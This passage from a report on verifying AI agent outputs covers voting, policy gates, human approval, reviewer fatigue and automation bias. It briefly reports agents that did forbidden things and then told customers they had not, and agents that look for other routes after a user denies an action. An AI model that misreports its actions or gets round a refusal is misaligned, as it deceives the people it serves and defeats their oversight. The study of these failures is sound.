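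Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. MAKER draws samples until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If a sample is right with probability p, and all wrong samples agree with one another (the worst case), the vote gets a step right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

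and all s steps right with that probability raised to the power s. For thirty steps at 95% each, a lead of two votes raises the chance of a perfect run from 21% to 92%, for a little over two samples per step. A lead of three raises it to 99.6%.

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, s. If each sample is right 95% of the time, a 90% chance of finishing without an error requires a lead of two votes for thirty steps and six votes for a million. Total compute therefore grows in proportion to s·ln(s), slightly faster than the length of the task. Voting on long stretches of work takes far more compute, because two samples match only if every move in them matches. By the same formulas, if the model is right on 99% of moves, voting on blocks of 1,000 moves takes more than 10,000 times as much compute as voting on single moves.

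The formula assumes that every step is equally easy, but a few were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. MAKER also discards any sample that is badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The model made mistakes in about one in ten very long responses, compared with roughly one in a thousand shorter ones. Discarding these samples hardly changed the average error rate, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such repeated errors are the ones that can make the vote choose a wrong answer.

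The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues knew every step in advance, supplied the strategy, and could tell whether two answers matched. A short program can solve the puzzle without any model. The researchers chose it to test whether a system can carry out a long plan, and it provides little evidence about whether a model can make one. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers when the model splits up the task itself.

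Some business tasks have steps like these. A refund assistant can read the order, find the price, apply the discount and subtract postage, and a system could use voting to check each result. Investigating a disputed charge is harder to divide up, because the next step depends on earlier findings.

### Verifiers that prefer their own model's work

Using the same model to write and to check can catch fewer errors if the model favours its own output. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could make it worse. Upgrading the verifier is therefore not a reliable way to fix the problem.

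A model's preference for its own draft does most harm when the draft isn't good enough, which can easily happen in ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that the research group Epoch AI does itself. An earlier report on the project, Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), gives graphic design and planning research projects as examples of these tasks. None of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. A model that favours its own draft may leave it unchanged when asked to check its work again.

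When Sedoc and colleagues used one model as both prover and verifier in a single call, it accepted every answer until they changed the prompt to require at least one challenge. It then caught about as many errors as the separate Haiku verifier, which had no such requirement, but its false alarm rate was twice as high.

The verifier can instead come from another developer. Lu and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that verification is particularly effective across model families. But a different model may still make the same mistakes, and it may have less knowledge of the subject, as Haiku did on the hardest questions.

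To measure how much a verifier favours its own model's output, an operator can give it known errors from that model and from another of similar strength, then compare the catch rates. The models need to be similar in strength because verifiers also miss more of a strong model's errors, which could look like favouritism. If the catch rate is lower for the verifier's own model, the operator should use that rate to decide whether the check is worth running.

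## Testing outputs and actions against fixed policies

A policy check tests whether the rules allow an output, whereas a verifier tests whether the output is correct. In the jacket example, if the assistant forgets to deduct postage and proposes refunding the full $136 the customer paid instead of $130, the refund still passes a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid. A true statement can also break a rule, for instance if the assistant tells one customer where another lives. Passing a policy check is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, but the check limits the damage from a mistake. Under the refund rule, the assistant can't refund more than $136 on this order.

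### What code decides and what a model decides

Format validation is done entirely by code. For example, a program can confirm that a proposed refund has an order number, a positive amount and a reason from a fixed list. The output of a model used as a checker needs format validation too. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens prompts to coding agents for confidential material, the checking model returned only 89.9% of its verdicts in the required format, and the software had to extract the rest by a fallback method.

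Code also enforces permission lists and spending limits. A permission list might let the assistant look up orders and issue refunds but not change a customer's bank details. A spending limit should cover totals as well as single payments, since an assistant limited to $100 per refund could still issue ten $100 refunds. The model's explanations cannot change the result of these checks, which is useful when the model is confidently wrong.

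A classifier for prohibited content combines a trained model, which scores a text for categories such as fraud, with code that compares the scores with a threshold the operator sets. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compared classifiers at thresholds that flagged at most 5% of safe items. The paper's own classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses, while the next best models caught about 66% of each.

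A model with a good overall score can still miss many violations when false alarms must be kept low. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash nearly matched the Iris classifier's F1 score on requests, which combines the catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct, but it caught only 46.6% of harmful requests at the 5% false alarm limit. Its scores clustered near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold missed many real violations. Ovalle and colleagues tested Iris on their own benchmark, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere. On public tests filtered to match their policy, the best large reasoning model did slightly better than Iris.

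The most flexible check is a model that judges each case against a written policy, because the operator can change the rules by editing the text. Its accuracy depends heavily on how the policy is written. The model in *PolicyGuard* blocked 96.5% of the prompts it should have blocked and 3.0% of the others, but with a one-line policy it blocked only 60.1% of the prompts it should have. A model can also misidentify which rules in a long policy apply. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a model given 51 to 100 rules judged 88.4% of cases correctly but identified exactly which rules applied in only 77.2%. This matters if some rules require blocking the case and others require asking a person.

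### A refund request at the gate

Operators can combine these checks in a gate, which runs before each proposed action takes effect and allows the action, blocks it or refers it to a person. Suppose the assistant proposes a $130 refund on order 4417 for the two jackets.

1. Code confirms that the request is well formed and that the assistant may issue refunds.
2. Code fetches the order, which shows $136 paid, delivery 12 days ago and no earlier refund.
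3. Code looks up the refund rules and tests those that the record can settle. The amount is below $136, and 12 days is within the 30-day limit.
4. A model reads the customer's messages and the warehouse's note, and scores the rules that depend on meaning, such as that worn clothes qualify only if they were faulty.
5. Code combines the results. A clear violation means block, an unclear result or an amount over $100 means ask, and anything else means allow.

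The refund breaks no rule, but it is over $100, so the gate sends it to a person. It would allow a $62 refund for one jacket and block a $160 refund calculated without the discount.

A gate can fail because it receives only part of the evidence. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested gates on agents in simulated airline and retail customer service. A model checked the evidence before each change to the database, but the software cut every message the model read to 800 characters. In one retail case, the order's status appeared at character 950. The model rejected a valid change five times because it couldn't confirm the status, and the gate then ended the conversation. Agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of runs without gates, and adding the gates didn't significantly reduce this rate. Im traced the truncation problem in only two runs, so it may not explain the whole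 result.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of actions break a rule, and a check has a 95% catch rate and a 5% false alarm rate. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 break a rule and the check stops 95 of them. It also stops 495 of the 9,900 permitted actions. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are right. If q is the share of actions that break a rule, d the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, then

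share of alarms that are right = q·d / (q·d + (1 − q)·f)

Catching every violation would raise the share of alarms that are correct only from 16% to 17%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 49%. The share is also higher when violations are more common. *StepShield* (2026) puts it at about 60% for a model judge with similar catch and false alarm rates when the violation rate is 8.1%.

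A check can be worth running even if most of its alarms are false. If each false alarm costs $1 and running the check costs almost nothing, this check breaks even once a violation costs about $5.21. This assumes that the person reviewing the alarms examines the last one as carefully as the first.

False alarms add up when a gate tests many rules. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested gates built on decision models, which return probabilities without writing text. The model scores each rule, and code uses the scores to decide whether to interrupt the action. With a one-sentence definition of each rule, a model called Jev had a false alarm rate of 2.5% per rule. But the gate applied 23 rules to every action, and it interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. If the false alarms had been independent, it would have interrupted about 44%, so they must have fallen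 on the same actions more often than chance would predict.

Adding examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover cut the share of harmless actions interrupted to 4.8% and raised the catch rate per rule from 89.3% to 98.2%. If 1% of actions were harmful, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from roughly 3% to 17%. On 60 harmless actions from new scenarios, the examples reduced interruptions from 15 to 4. Beno's company sells such a gate and the test actions were synthetic, so the rates will probably be somewhat different on operators' own traffic.

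Decision models are cheap enough to run on every action. Jev cost 46 cents per thousand requests with the examples included. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev and a similar model with ordinary LLM judges at scoring text against written criteria. The LLMs cost 16 to 357 times as much and were significantly more accurate in only a minority of comparisons.

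### How well agents follow written rules

The gate has fewer violations to catch when the agent follows the policy on its own. The τ-bench tests measure how well agents do this in simulated customer service. An agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database, and is supposed to follow a written policy as it does so. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. Some versions are now nearly solved. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* lists the open model Qwen3.5-397B at 81.5% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a version from 2025, 84.4% on retail and 97.8% on telecom.

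Results depend heavily on the set-up. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists GPT-5.4 at 98.9%, but *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports 38.4% for the same model on telecom tasks from the same benchmark. Such tests can differ in the model's settings, the software around it and the simulated customer.

Agents do much worse when they have to find the rules first. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) spreads a bank's products, procedures and tools over about 700 documents. In March 2026, the best agent completed 25.5% of tasks on a single try, and no agent completed more than 13.4% on all four tries. Even when the researchers supplied the right documents, the best agent reached only 39.7%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. Newer models have roughly doubled the single-try score, with Qwen3.8 Max first at 51.3% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*.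 The top score is similar on HANDBOOK.md, which tests whether agents follow company policy through long tasks. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists Claude Opus 5.5 first at 52.3%.

An agent can also break rules and still leave the final database correct. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scored the result and the process separately in 840 runs by seven models, covering banking, insurance and four other regulated fields. The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but they both reached it and met every process requirement in only 13.8%. For example, an agent might file a customer's dispute correctly without mentioning that the bank also needs written confirmation. A run failed if the agent missed any requirement, however minor, so these figures don't measure serious harm.

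A policy test needs to check the record of an agent's actions, because the agent's own account of them can be false. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking agents, describes cases in which an agent did something forbidden and then told the customer that it hadn't.

### Rigid rules against model judges

Code checks and model judges catch different violations. In the test by Yu and colleagues, 466 runs reached the right result but broke a process requirement. The model judge alone caught 329 of them, code alone caught 38, and both caught 99. Code checked the order of events and whether the agent had permission to use a tool, while the judge looked for problems such as misleading promises. The software submitted a form only after the customer confirmed it, which made some violations impossible and left less for the code to catch.

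Im compared the two on 120 human-labelled runs. In 11 of these, the agent made a change that the policy forbade, and in 55 it did everything correctly.

| Check | Forbidden changes caught, of 11 | Correct runs failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, given the policy | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, not given the policy | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 11 | 40 |
| Code that compares expected and actual changes | 11 | 2 |

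The policy made no useful difference to the weaker judge and made the stronger one far too strict. The code did best, but it used the benchmark's answer key, which states whether each task should change the database. An operator would have to supply that information for each type of request. The code also checked only whether a change was expected and whether one occurred. It caught only 24 of the 53 runs that people judged to have mishandled the decision to change the database. Most of the runs it missed contained an expected change with the wrong details or at the wrong time.

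Coded rules can also be too strict. Kang and colleagues tested a set of them on 50 airline tasks. The rules raised the agent's success rate from 86.5% to 96.9% on tasks where it had to prevent a forbidden change, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where it had to make a permitted one. When GPT-5.4 instead checked each proposed change against a checklist, the rates were 100% and 44.2%. The coded rules did make the agent more predictable. With them, it succeeded on all four tries at 19.2% of the permitted changes, close to its single-try rate of 21.2%. With no check, it also succeeded on all four tries at 19.2%, but its single-try rate was 43.3%.

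Rigid rules fail on cases that nobody foresaw. If a parcel takes 35 days to arrive, a 30-day limit counted from the date of purchase makes it impossible to return. A model that reads the customer's message could notice this, but it might also believe a false story. A sensible compromise is to let the model refer such cases to a person but not let it approve a payment that a coded limit forbids.

Neither kind of check can settle what an unclear policy means. Im's two human annotators agreed on whether a run complied with the policy in only 65% of cases, and in 74% after discussing the criteria. When a policy is unclear, rewriting it may help more than changing the check.

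### Rejecting a draft and trying again

An agent's message can break a policy even if the agent takes no other action. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a discount that its chatbot had promised by mistake. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, cite this case and propose a method in which one model writes a draft and n checkers vote on it independently. The system releases the draft if at least k checkers approve. Otherwise, the model writes a new draft and the checkers vote again. Unlike self-consistency, this method doesn't require matching answers, so it also works for emails.

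If each checker approves a certain kind of draft with probability a, the majority-voting formula gives the chance P(a) that such a draft passes, with a in place of p and the sum starting at k approvals instead of a bare majority.

Let b be the share of drafts that are bad, and let checkers approve good drafts with probability a₁ and bad ones with probability a₂. Then

share of released drafts that are bad = b·P(a₂) / [b·P(a₂) + (1 − b)·P(a₁)]

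The denominator of this fraction is the share of drafts that pass, so the average number of drafts needed is one divided by that share.

In one test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem, then a user insisted on a wrong answer, and the model's final answer was wrong 62% of the time. Checkers approved 73% of good answers and 21% of bad ones. If an answer needs at least three approvals out of six to be released, 95% of good answers and 11% of bad ones pass, so about 15% of released answers are wrong. The measured error rate was 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single draft. Watts and Sokol state that they required four approvals, but their formula gives the 15.5% they predicted only with three. With four, it gives less than 4%.

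In a second test, a customer-service bot built on GPT-3.5 had to keep a passcode secret, and the method cut the share of replies that revealed it from 22% to 3.2%. Both tests used old models and a single prompt each, so they show that the method can work but not how much it would help a current system.

Retrying also gives the model more chances to produce an error that the checkers miss. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a mistake that every checker approves. If 43% of drafts pass, as in the mathematics example, that mistake appears in about 2.3% of released answers, and adding checkers can't remove it. For the mathematics problem, Watts and Sokol estimate that the method could reach one failure in a trillion at roughly 110 times the cost of a single draft. Their proof requires that checkers approve some safe answer more often than any unsafe one, and they acknowledge that nobody can fully guarantee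 this when there are so many possible answers.

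## Approval by a person

When a gate refers a refund to a person, they may notice things that no rule covers, such as a customer's message that doesn't match the order. The customer-service example assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of errors, but recent studies of people checking AI agents found much lower catch rates.

### When the person looks

An operator can require a person to approve each action. The system pauses before every refund, email or change to a record until the person allows or refuses it. This can stop a mistake before it takes effect, but the person sees one step at a time and may have to answer hundreds of requests.

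Approving a plan takes one decision. The assistant lists the steps it will take, such as looking up the order, applying the 15% discount, deducting postage and issuing the refund. The person can correct a misunderstanding before any work starts, but won't catch a mistake the assistant makes while carrying out a good plan, such as reading the wrong price.

A person can also review the finished result and see all the changes at once. This works only if the changes haven't taken effect yet or the operator can undo them. Auditing a sample afterwards takes the least effort. Staff might re-examine 2% of completed refunds, which prevents few errors directly but shows how common they are and what causes them.

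People seem to read plans more critically than single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run an action but reject 39% of plans. Some of those users probably just changed their minds, so 39% isn't an error rate. Plans also contain more information than most approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show a single line of raw command text. Some only ask whether to allow the action, so the user has to guess what it does.

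### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check. In Los Angeles, court attorneys check whether debt collectors qualify for a default judgment, a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant hasn't responded. They have about four minutes per case to verify over a dozen requirements in files that average 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students applied the same requirements and took 14 minutes per case. In a random sample of 92 requests, none of which the court had rejected, the students found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

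A reviewer also needs to know how to do the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who hand work to an automated system gradually lose the skills they need to spot its mistakes. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies, and the long-run effect of using AI agents is still uncertain. But a firm whose staff no longer calculate refunds may want them to do a few by hand each week.

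The reviewer needs information that didn't come from the model. Somebody who reads only the assistant's summary, "customer returned two jackets", can't discover that the warehouse received only one. Adding a link to the warehouse record is an easy fix.

Finally, the reviewer needs to be able to refuse. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described skipping review under time pressure. A team that measures its reviewers only by how many cases they clear discourages refusals. Agents often look for another way to do what a user has just denied, so a refusal is safer if it blocks the outcome, such as any payment on this order, rather than one particular command.

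A formal duty to check does not provide any of these things. Lawyers must verify what they file, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cites a database that lists more than 2,293 incidents of AI hallucinations in legal filings.

### Small errors in long records

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

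In the first, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could edit its plans, take over the browser and approve important actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Participants did better at adding a pizza to a shopping cart, where one of nine attempts went wrong.

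The second study tested three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still make a mistake, such as copying the wrong price.

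For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were right | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
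| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the two extra correct judgments came from fewer false alarms. With only 12 people, the study could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the new interface made people more confident in the cases where they were wrong, so an operator shouldn't skip a second check just because the reviewer is confident.

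These participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. Several said they wouldn't put in this much effort in everyday life, so the catch rate in routine work may be lower than 54%.

### Prompts that people stop reading

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, approval fatigue means that people who face many approval prompts stop looking closely at what they approve. Some then switch the prompts off.

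*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents that deleted, overwrote or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with user review were a contributing factor in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including a few of those 80, the prompt gave users too little information to judge the action. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code the file contains.

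The complaints show two common ways approval fails, and more careful reading would fix neither. The figure of 105 out of 290 doesn't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely post publicly when an approval prompt has saved their files.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent work on a provisional copy of the files and having the user review all the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99%) with fewer interruptions. In 11 further tasks with hidden destructive effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight and left the changes from the other three for the user to reject, which a tired user might not do. A business could similarly hold refunds until somebody has checked the day's list, but a later review can't take back a secret that the agent has already passed on.

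The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue by itself. If 99% of actions are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all actions. Anthropic tested attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a model screens the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

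Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a missed command would have done them little harm. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode blocks safe ones. Even so, 13.6% is far below the 80% catch rate used in the customer-service example. Using the lower rate there would raise the error cost at which the $3 reviewer pays for itself from about $95 to $560. Review would still be worthwhile for $20,000 transfers, but it would save about $106 per case instead of $637.

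Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. The reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first C cases. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each case, down to a minimum of 20%:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of cases reviewed so far. With C = 25, the chance is 60% at the 45th case and 20% from the 65th. Sending the reviewer one more case may catch a danger there, but it lowers the chance of catching any that come later.

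Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them hard to judge. With C = 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest-looking 64% of actions let 42% through. With C = 50, the best share to send was 72%, which let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

Much of this is simulated. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and was the only person who labelled the actions, and the three "reviewers" whose disagreements the study measured were LLMs playing different characters. The risk scores, however, came from a real screening system, which used fixed rules for clear cases and an LLM for the rest. As Turan acknowledges, the finding that more review can be less safe follows directly from the assumed curve.

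Anthropic's experiment supports Turan's description of a reviewer who catches less over time, but not the assumption that the reviewer begins by catching everything. The testers missed more than 80% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Cutting the number of prompts therefore probably helps, but it won't make someone a good reviewer if the prompts are hard to judge or the person expects them all to be harmless.

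### Trusting the model too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones, who did best. Real AI products may err less often, which could make their users even less watchful.

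Showing reviewers the model's reasoning may not help them catch its mistakes. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a misleading answer from a model often kept a wrong diagnosis or did worse, and seeing its chain of thought didn't reduce the effect. Reasoning that supports a wrong answer can make it look right, much like the reasonable-looking process in the browser studies.

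People can also give a model too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a study of 227 radiologists whose average accuracy didn't improve with AI help, even though the AI outperformed most of them. The researchers call this automation neglect. There is also evidence that physicians in ordinary practice don't copy a model's writing wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without the chatbot's help, although the result would have been the same if physicians had ignored the chatbot.

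### People, models and both together

An operator deciding whether to add a reviewer needs to know how a person working with a model performs compared with the model alone. Three recent trials measured both, and also measured people working without the model.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, nearly all physicians, and counted how often the right diagnosis was among their top three. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) scored the diagnostic reasoning of 70 physicians who used a customised GPT-4. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students decide whether debt cases met seven legal requirements, with or without an assistant that cited passages in the files. The law figures below are averages over the seven requirements.

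| Trial | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney cases (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 77.1% | 57.5% |
| General diagnosis (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 87–90% | 82–85% |
| Debt cases (Worledge and colleagues) | 88% | 93% | 94% |

The model improved people's results in all three trials, but adding a person didn't clearly improve the model's results, and in the kidney trial it made them much worse. In 178 cases, the participant was wrong at first and the model, GPT-5, was right, but participants switched to the right diagnosis in only 85 of them. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong because of the model's advice.

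These participants had a high false alarm rate, because they rejected many correct suggestions. If such a reviewer had accepted or replaced each of GPT-5's diagnoses before it went out, more of the final diagnoses would have been wrong than with no review. Bentegeac and colleagues caution against concluding that the model should work alone. Their written cases gave tidy information about a single diagnosis, whereas real records have many gaps and irrelevant details, which a person at the bedside may handle better.

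How the person and the model work together also matters. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with an LLM and 74% without it. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. Everett and colleagues got a larger gain with a model that compared its own assessment with the physician's and pointed out where they disagreed. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the model's view first and 82% when they committed to their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. Answering first, which is often recommended for avoiding automation bias, therefore had no clear benefit in this study. The model's assessment was supposed to be independent but appeared to follow the physician's when the model had access to it, so each needs to answer before seeing the other's view.

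The law trial provides the strongest evidence for human review. Students with the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, although these differences may be due to chance. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes and were 26% faster than students without it. The largest improvements came on requirements that involve searching many pages for a specific fact. However, students had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as court staff have.

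In the same trial, students using the assistant spent about 37 seconds on each requirement, which costs about 34 cents at the average American wage. If review adds one percentage point to the model's accuracy, it pays for itself when an error costs more than about $34. A lawyer's time would cost more, but a wrong court judgment usually does far more than $34 of harm.

### More code with less review

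Evidence from one software company suggests that people can review less without an obvious drop in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers after the company set a goal of using AI to double code changes per developer. The company reached the goal in ten months. Changes grew faster than the number of reviewers, so each reviewer had to handle about twice as many.

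The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Automated AI review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%. Yet the share of changes that reverted an earlier one didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks.

But reverts are a poor measure of missed errors. Somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. If 4% of changes contain a defect and developers revert a quarter of those, the revert rate is 1%. If the defect rate rose to 5% but developers reverted only a fifth of the defective changes, perhaps because fewer people had read the code, the revert rate would still be 1%. Slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, may never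 lead to a revert.

He and colleagues also note that rapid growth in the number of changes can dilute the revert rate. They conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out hidden harms. The automated reviewers may have caught many of the errors that people used to catch. So the study is good evidence against a collapse in quality, but only weak evidence that human review had been adding little.

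Other organisations haven't cut back on human review as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code changes at 224 organisations and found that a person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with traceable AI use.

A sample audit measures missed errors more directly. An expert re-examines a random selection of approved cases, with enough time and without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments this way, with three trained students checking each case. They found that the court should have denied 4% of them outright and granted 10% for a smaller amount. Counting the judgments that the court later reversed would not have revealed these errors, since most of the defendants had never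 responded to the lawsuit.

An operator can also plant known errors among the cases awaiting approval, as Anthropic did, as long as the system discards them before they take effect. If reviewers stop 20 out of 50, their catch rate is about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. That is enough to show that the 80% in the customer-service example was too optimistic. At a 40% catch rate, the reviewer would be worth paying for only when an error costs more than about $190.

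## What each technique gains at equal cost

Comparing the gains that papers report is a poor way to choose a technique, because the papers use different models, baselines and budgets. Voting added 17.9 points for PaLM-540B on GSM8K but only 1.2 in Loo's test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, where a single answer was already right 98% of the time, so no technique could have added more than two points.

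The share of remaining errors removed allows for this:

share removed = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (1 − old accuracy)

By this measure, voting removed 41% of PaLM's errors and 60% of Gemini's, although Gemini had at most ten errors to begin with.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of techniques, even within one study. In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions by how often Llama 3.1 70B got them right in one try. They then averaged the results of several techniques, including voting, at 15 to 20 times the compute of a single answer.

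| Questions | Accuracy, one answer | Accuracy, 15–20 times the compute | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 94.4% | 96.6% | 2.2 | 39% |
| Medium | 53.0% | 61.5% | 8.5 | 18% |
| Hard | 8.4% | 17.4% | 9.0 | 10% |

Extra compute gained the most percentage points on hard questions but removed the largest share of errors on easy ones. The gain in points determines whether a check is worth running, since the rule multiplies it by the cost of an error. The share of errors removed is more useful for guessing how much a technique would help a different system. An assistant that is wrong in 4% of cases can't gain nine points, but a technique might remove a third of its errors. This is only a guess, because the errors that a good system still makes may be harder to fix.

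In *GitOfThoughts* (2026), having a verifier pick the best of several attempts raised accuracy by 2.5 points, or one more correct answer, but used 6.4 times as many tokens. A fair test has to give the simplest alternative the same token budget.

### Reviewing an answer or asking again

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared self-correction and several other methods with voting that generated the same number of tokens. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Mirzaei drew 16 answers per question and used them to work out how accurate voting would be at different token counts.

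In Self-Refine, the model answers a question, then criticises and rewrites its answer three times. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% on MATH-500 this way, using 2,627 tokens per question. It got the same score with a single unreviewed answer, which used 543 tokens. Voting with the same token budget as Self-Refine scored 73.0%.

No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Ten comparisons showed a significantly worse result, and in all ten the model inspected its own output. Only two of the ten remained significant after a correction for all 36 tests, but self-inspection scored below voting in all 18 comparisons that involved it.

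Another method, Reflexion, lets the model retry only if it marks its own answer wrong. The smallest model marked every answer right, so it never retried, and its respectable score was that of a single answer. An operator who adds a self-check should record how often it changes an answer.

Mirzaei also gave each model eight of its own answers and asked it to pick the best. On MATH-500, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% this way, while taking the most common of the same eight answers scored 69.3%. For the largest model, the scores were 71.3% and 72.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap narrowed mainly because the largest model usually picked the most common answer.

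The study tested small models on mathematics and capped each response at 1,024 tokens. The cap cut off some long solutions, which hurts a method with one final answer more than it hurts a vote. With the largest model, on the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 points to 4.5 and was no longer significant, while picking beat an equal-cost vote by 2.7 points. The case against rewriting is therefore stronger than the case against picking. The study also provides little evidence about emails or summaries, where a system can't count matching answers and self-review has fewer alternatives.

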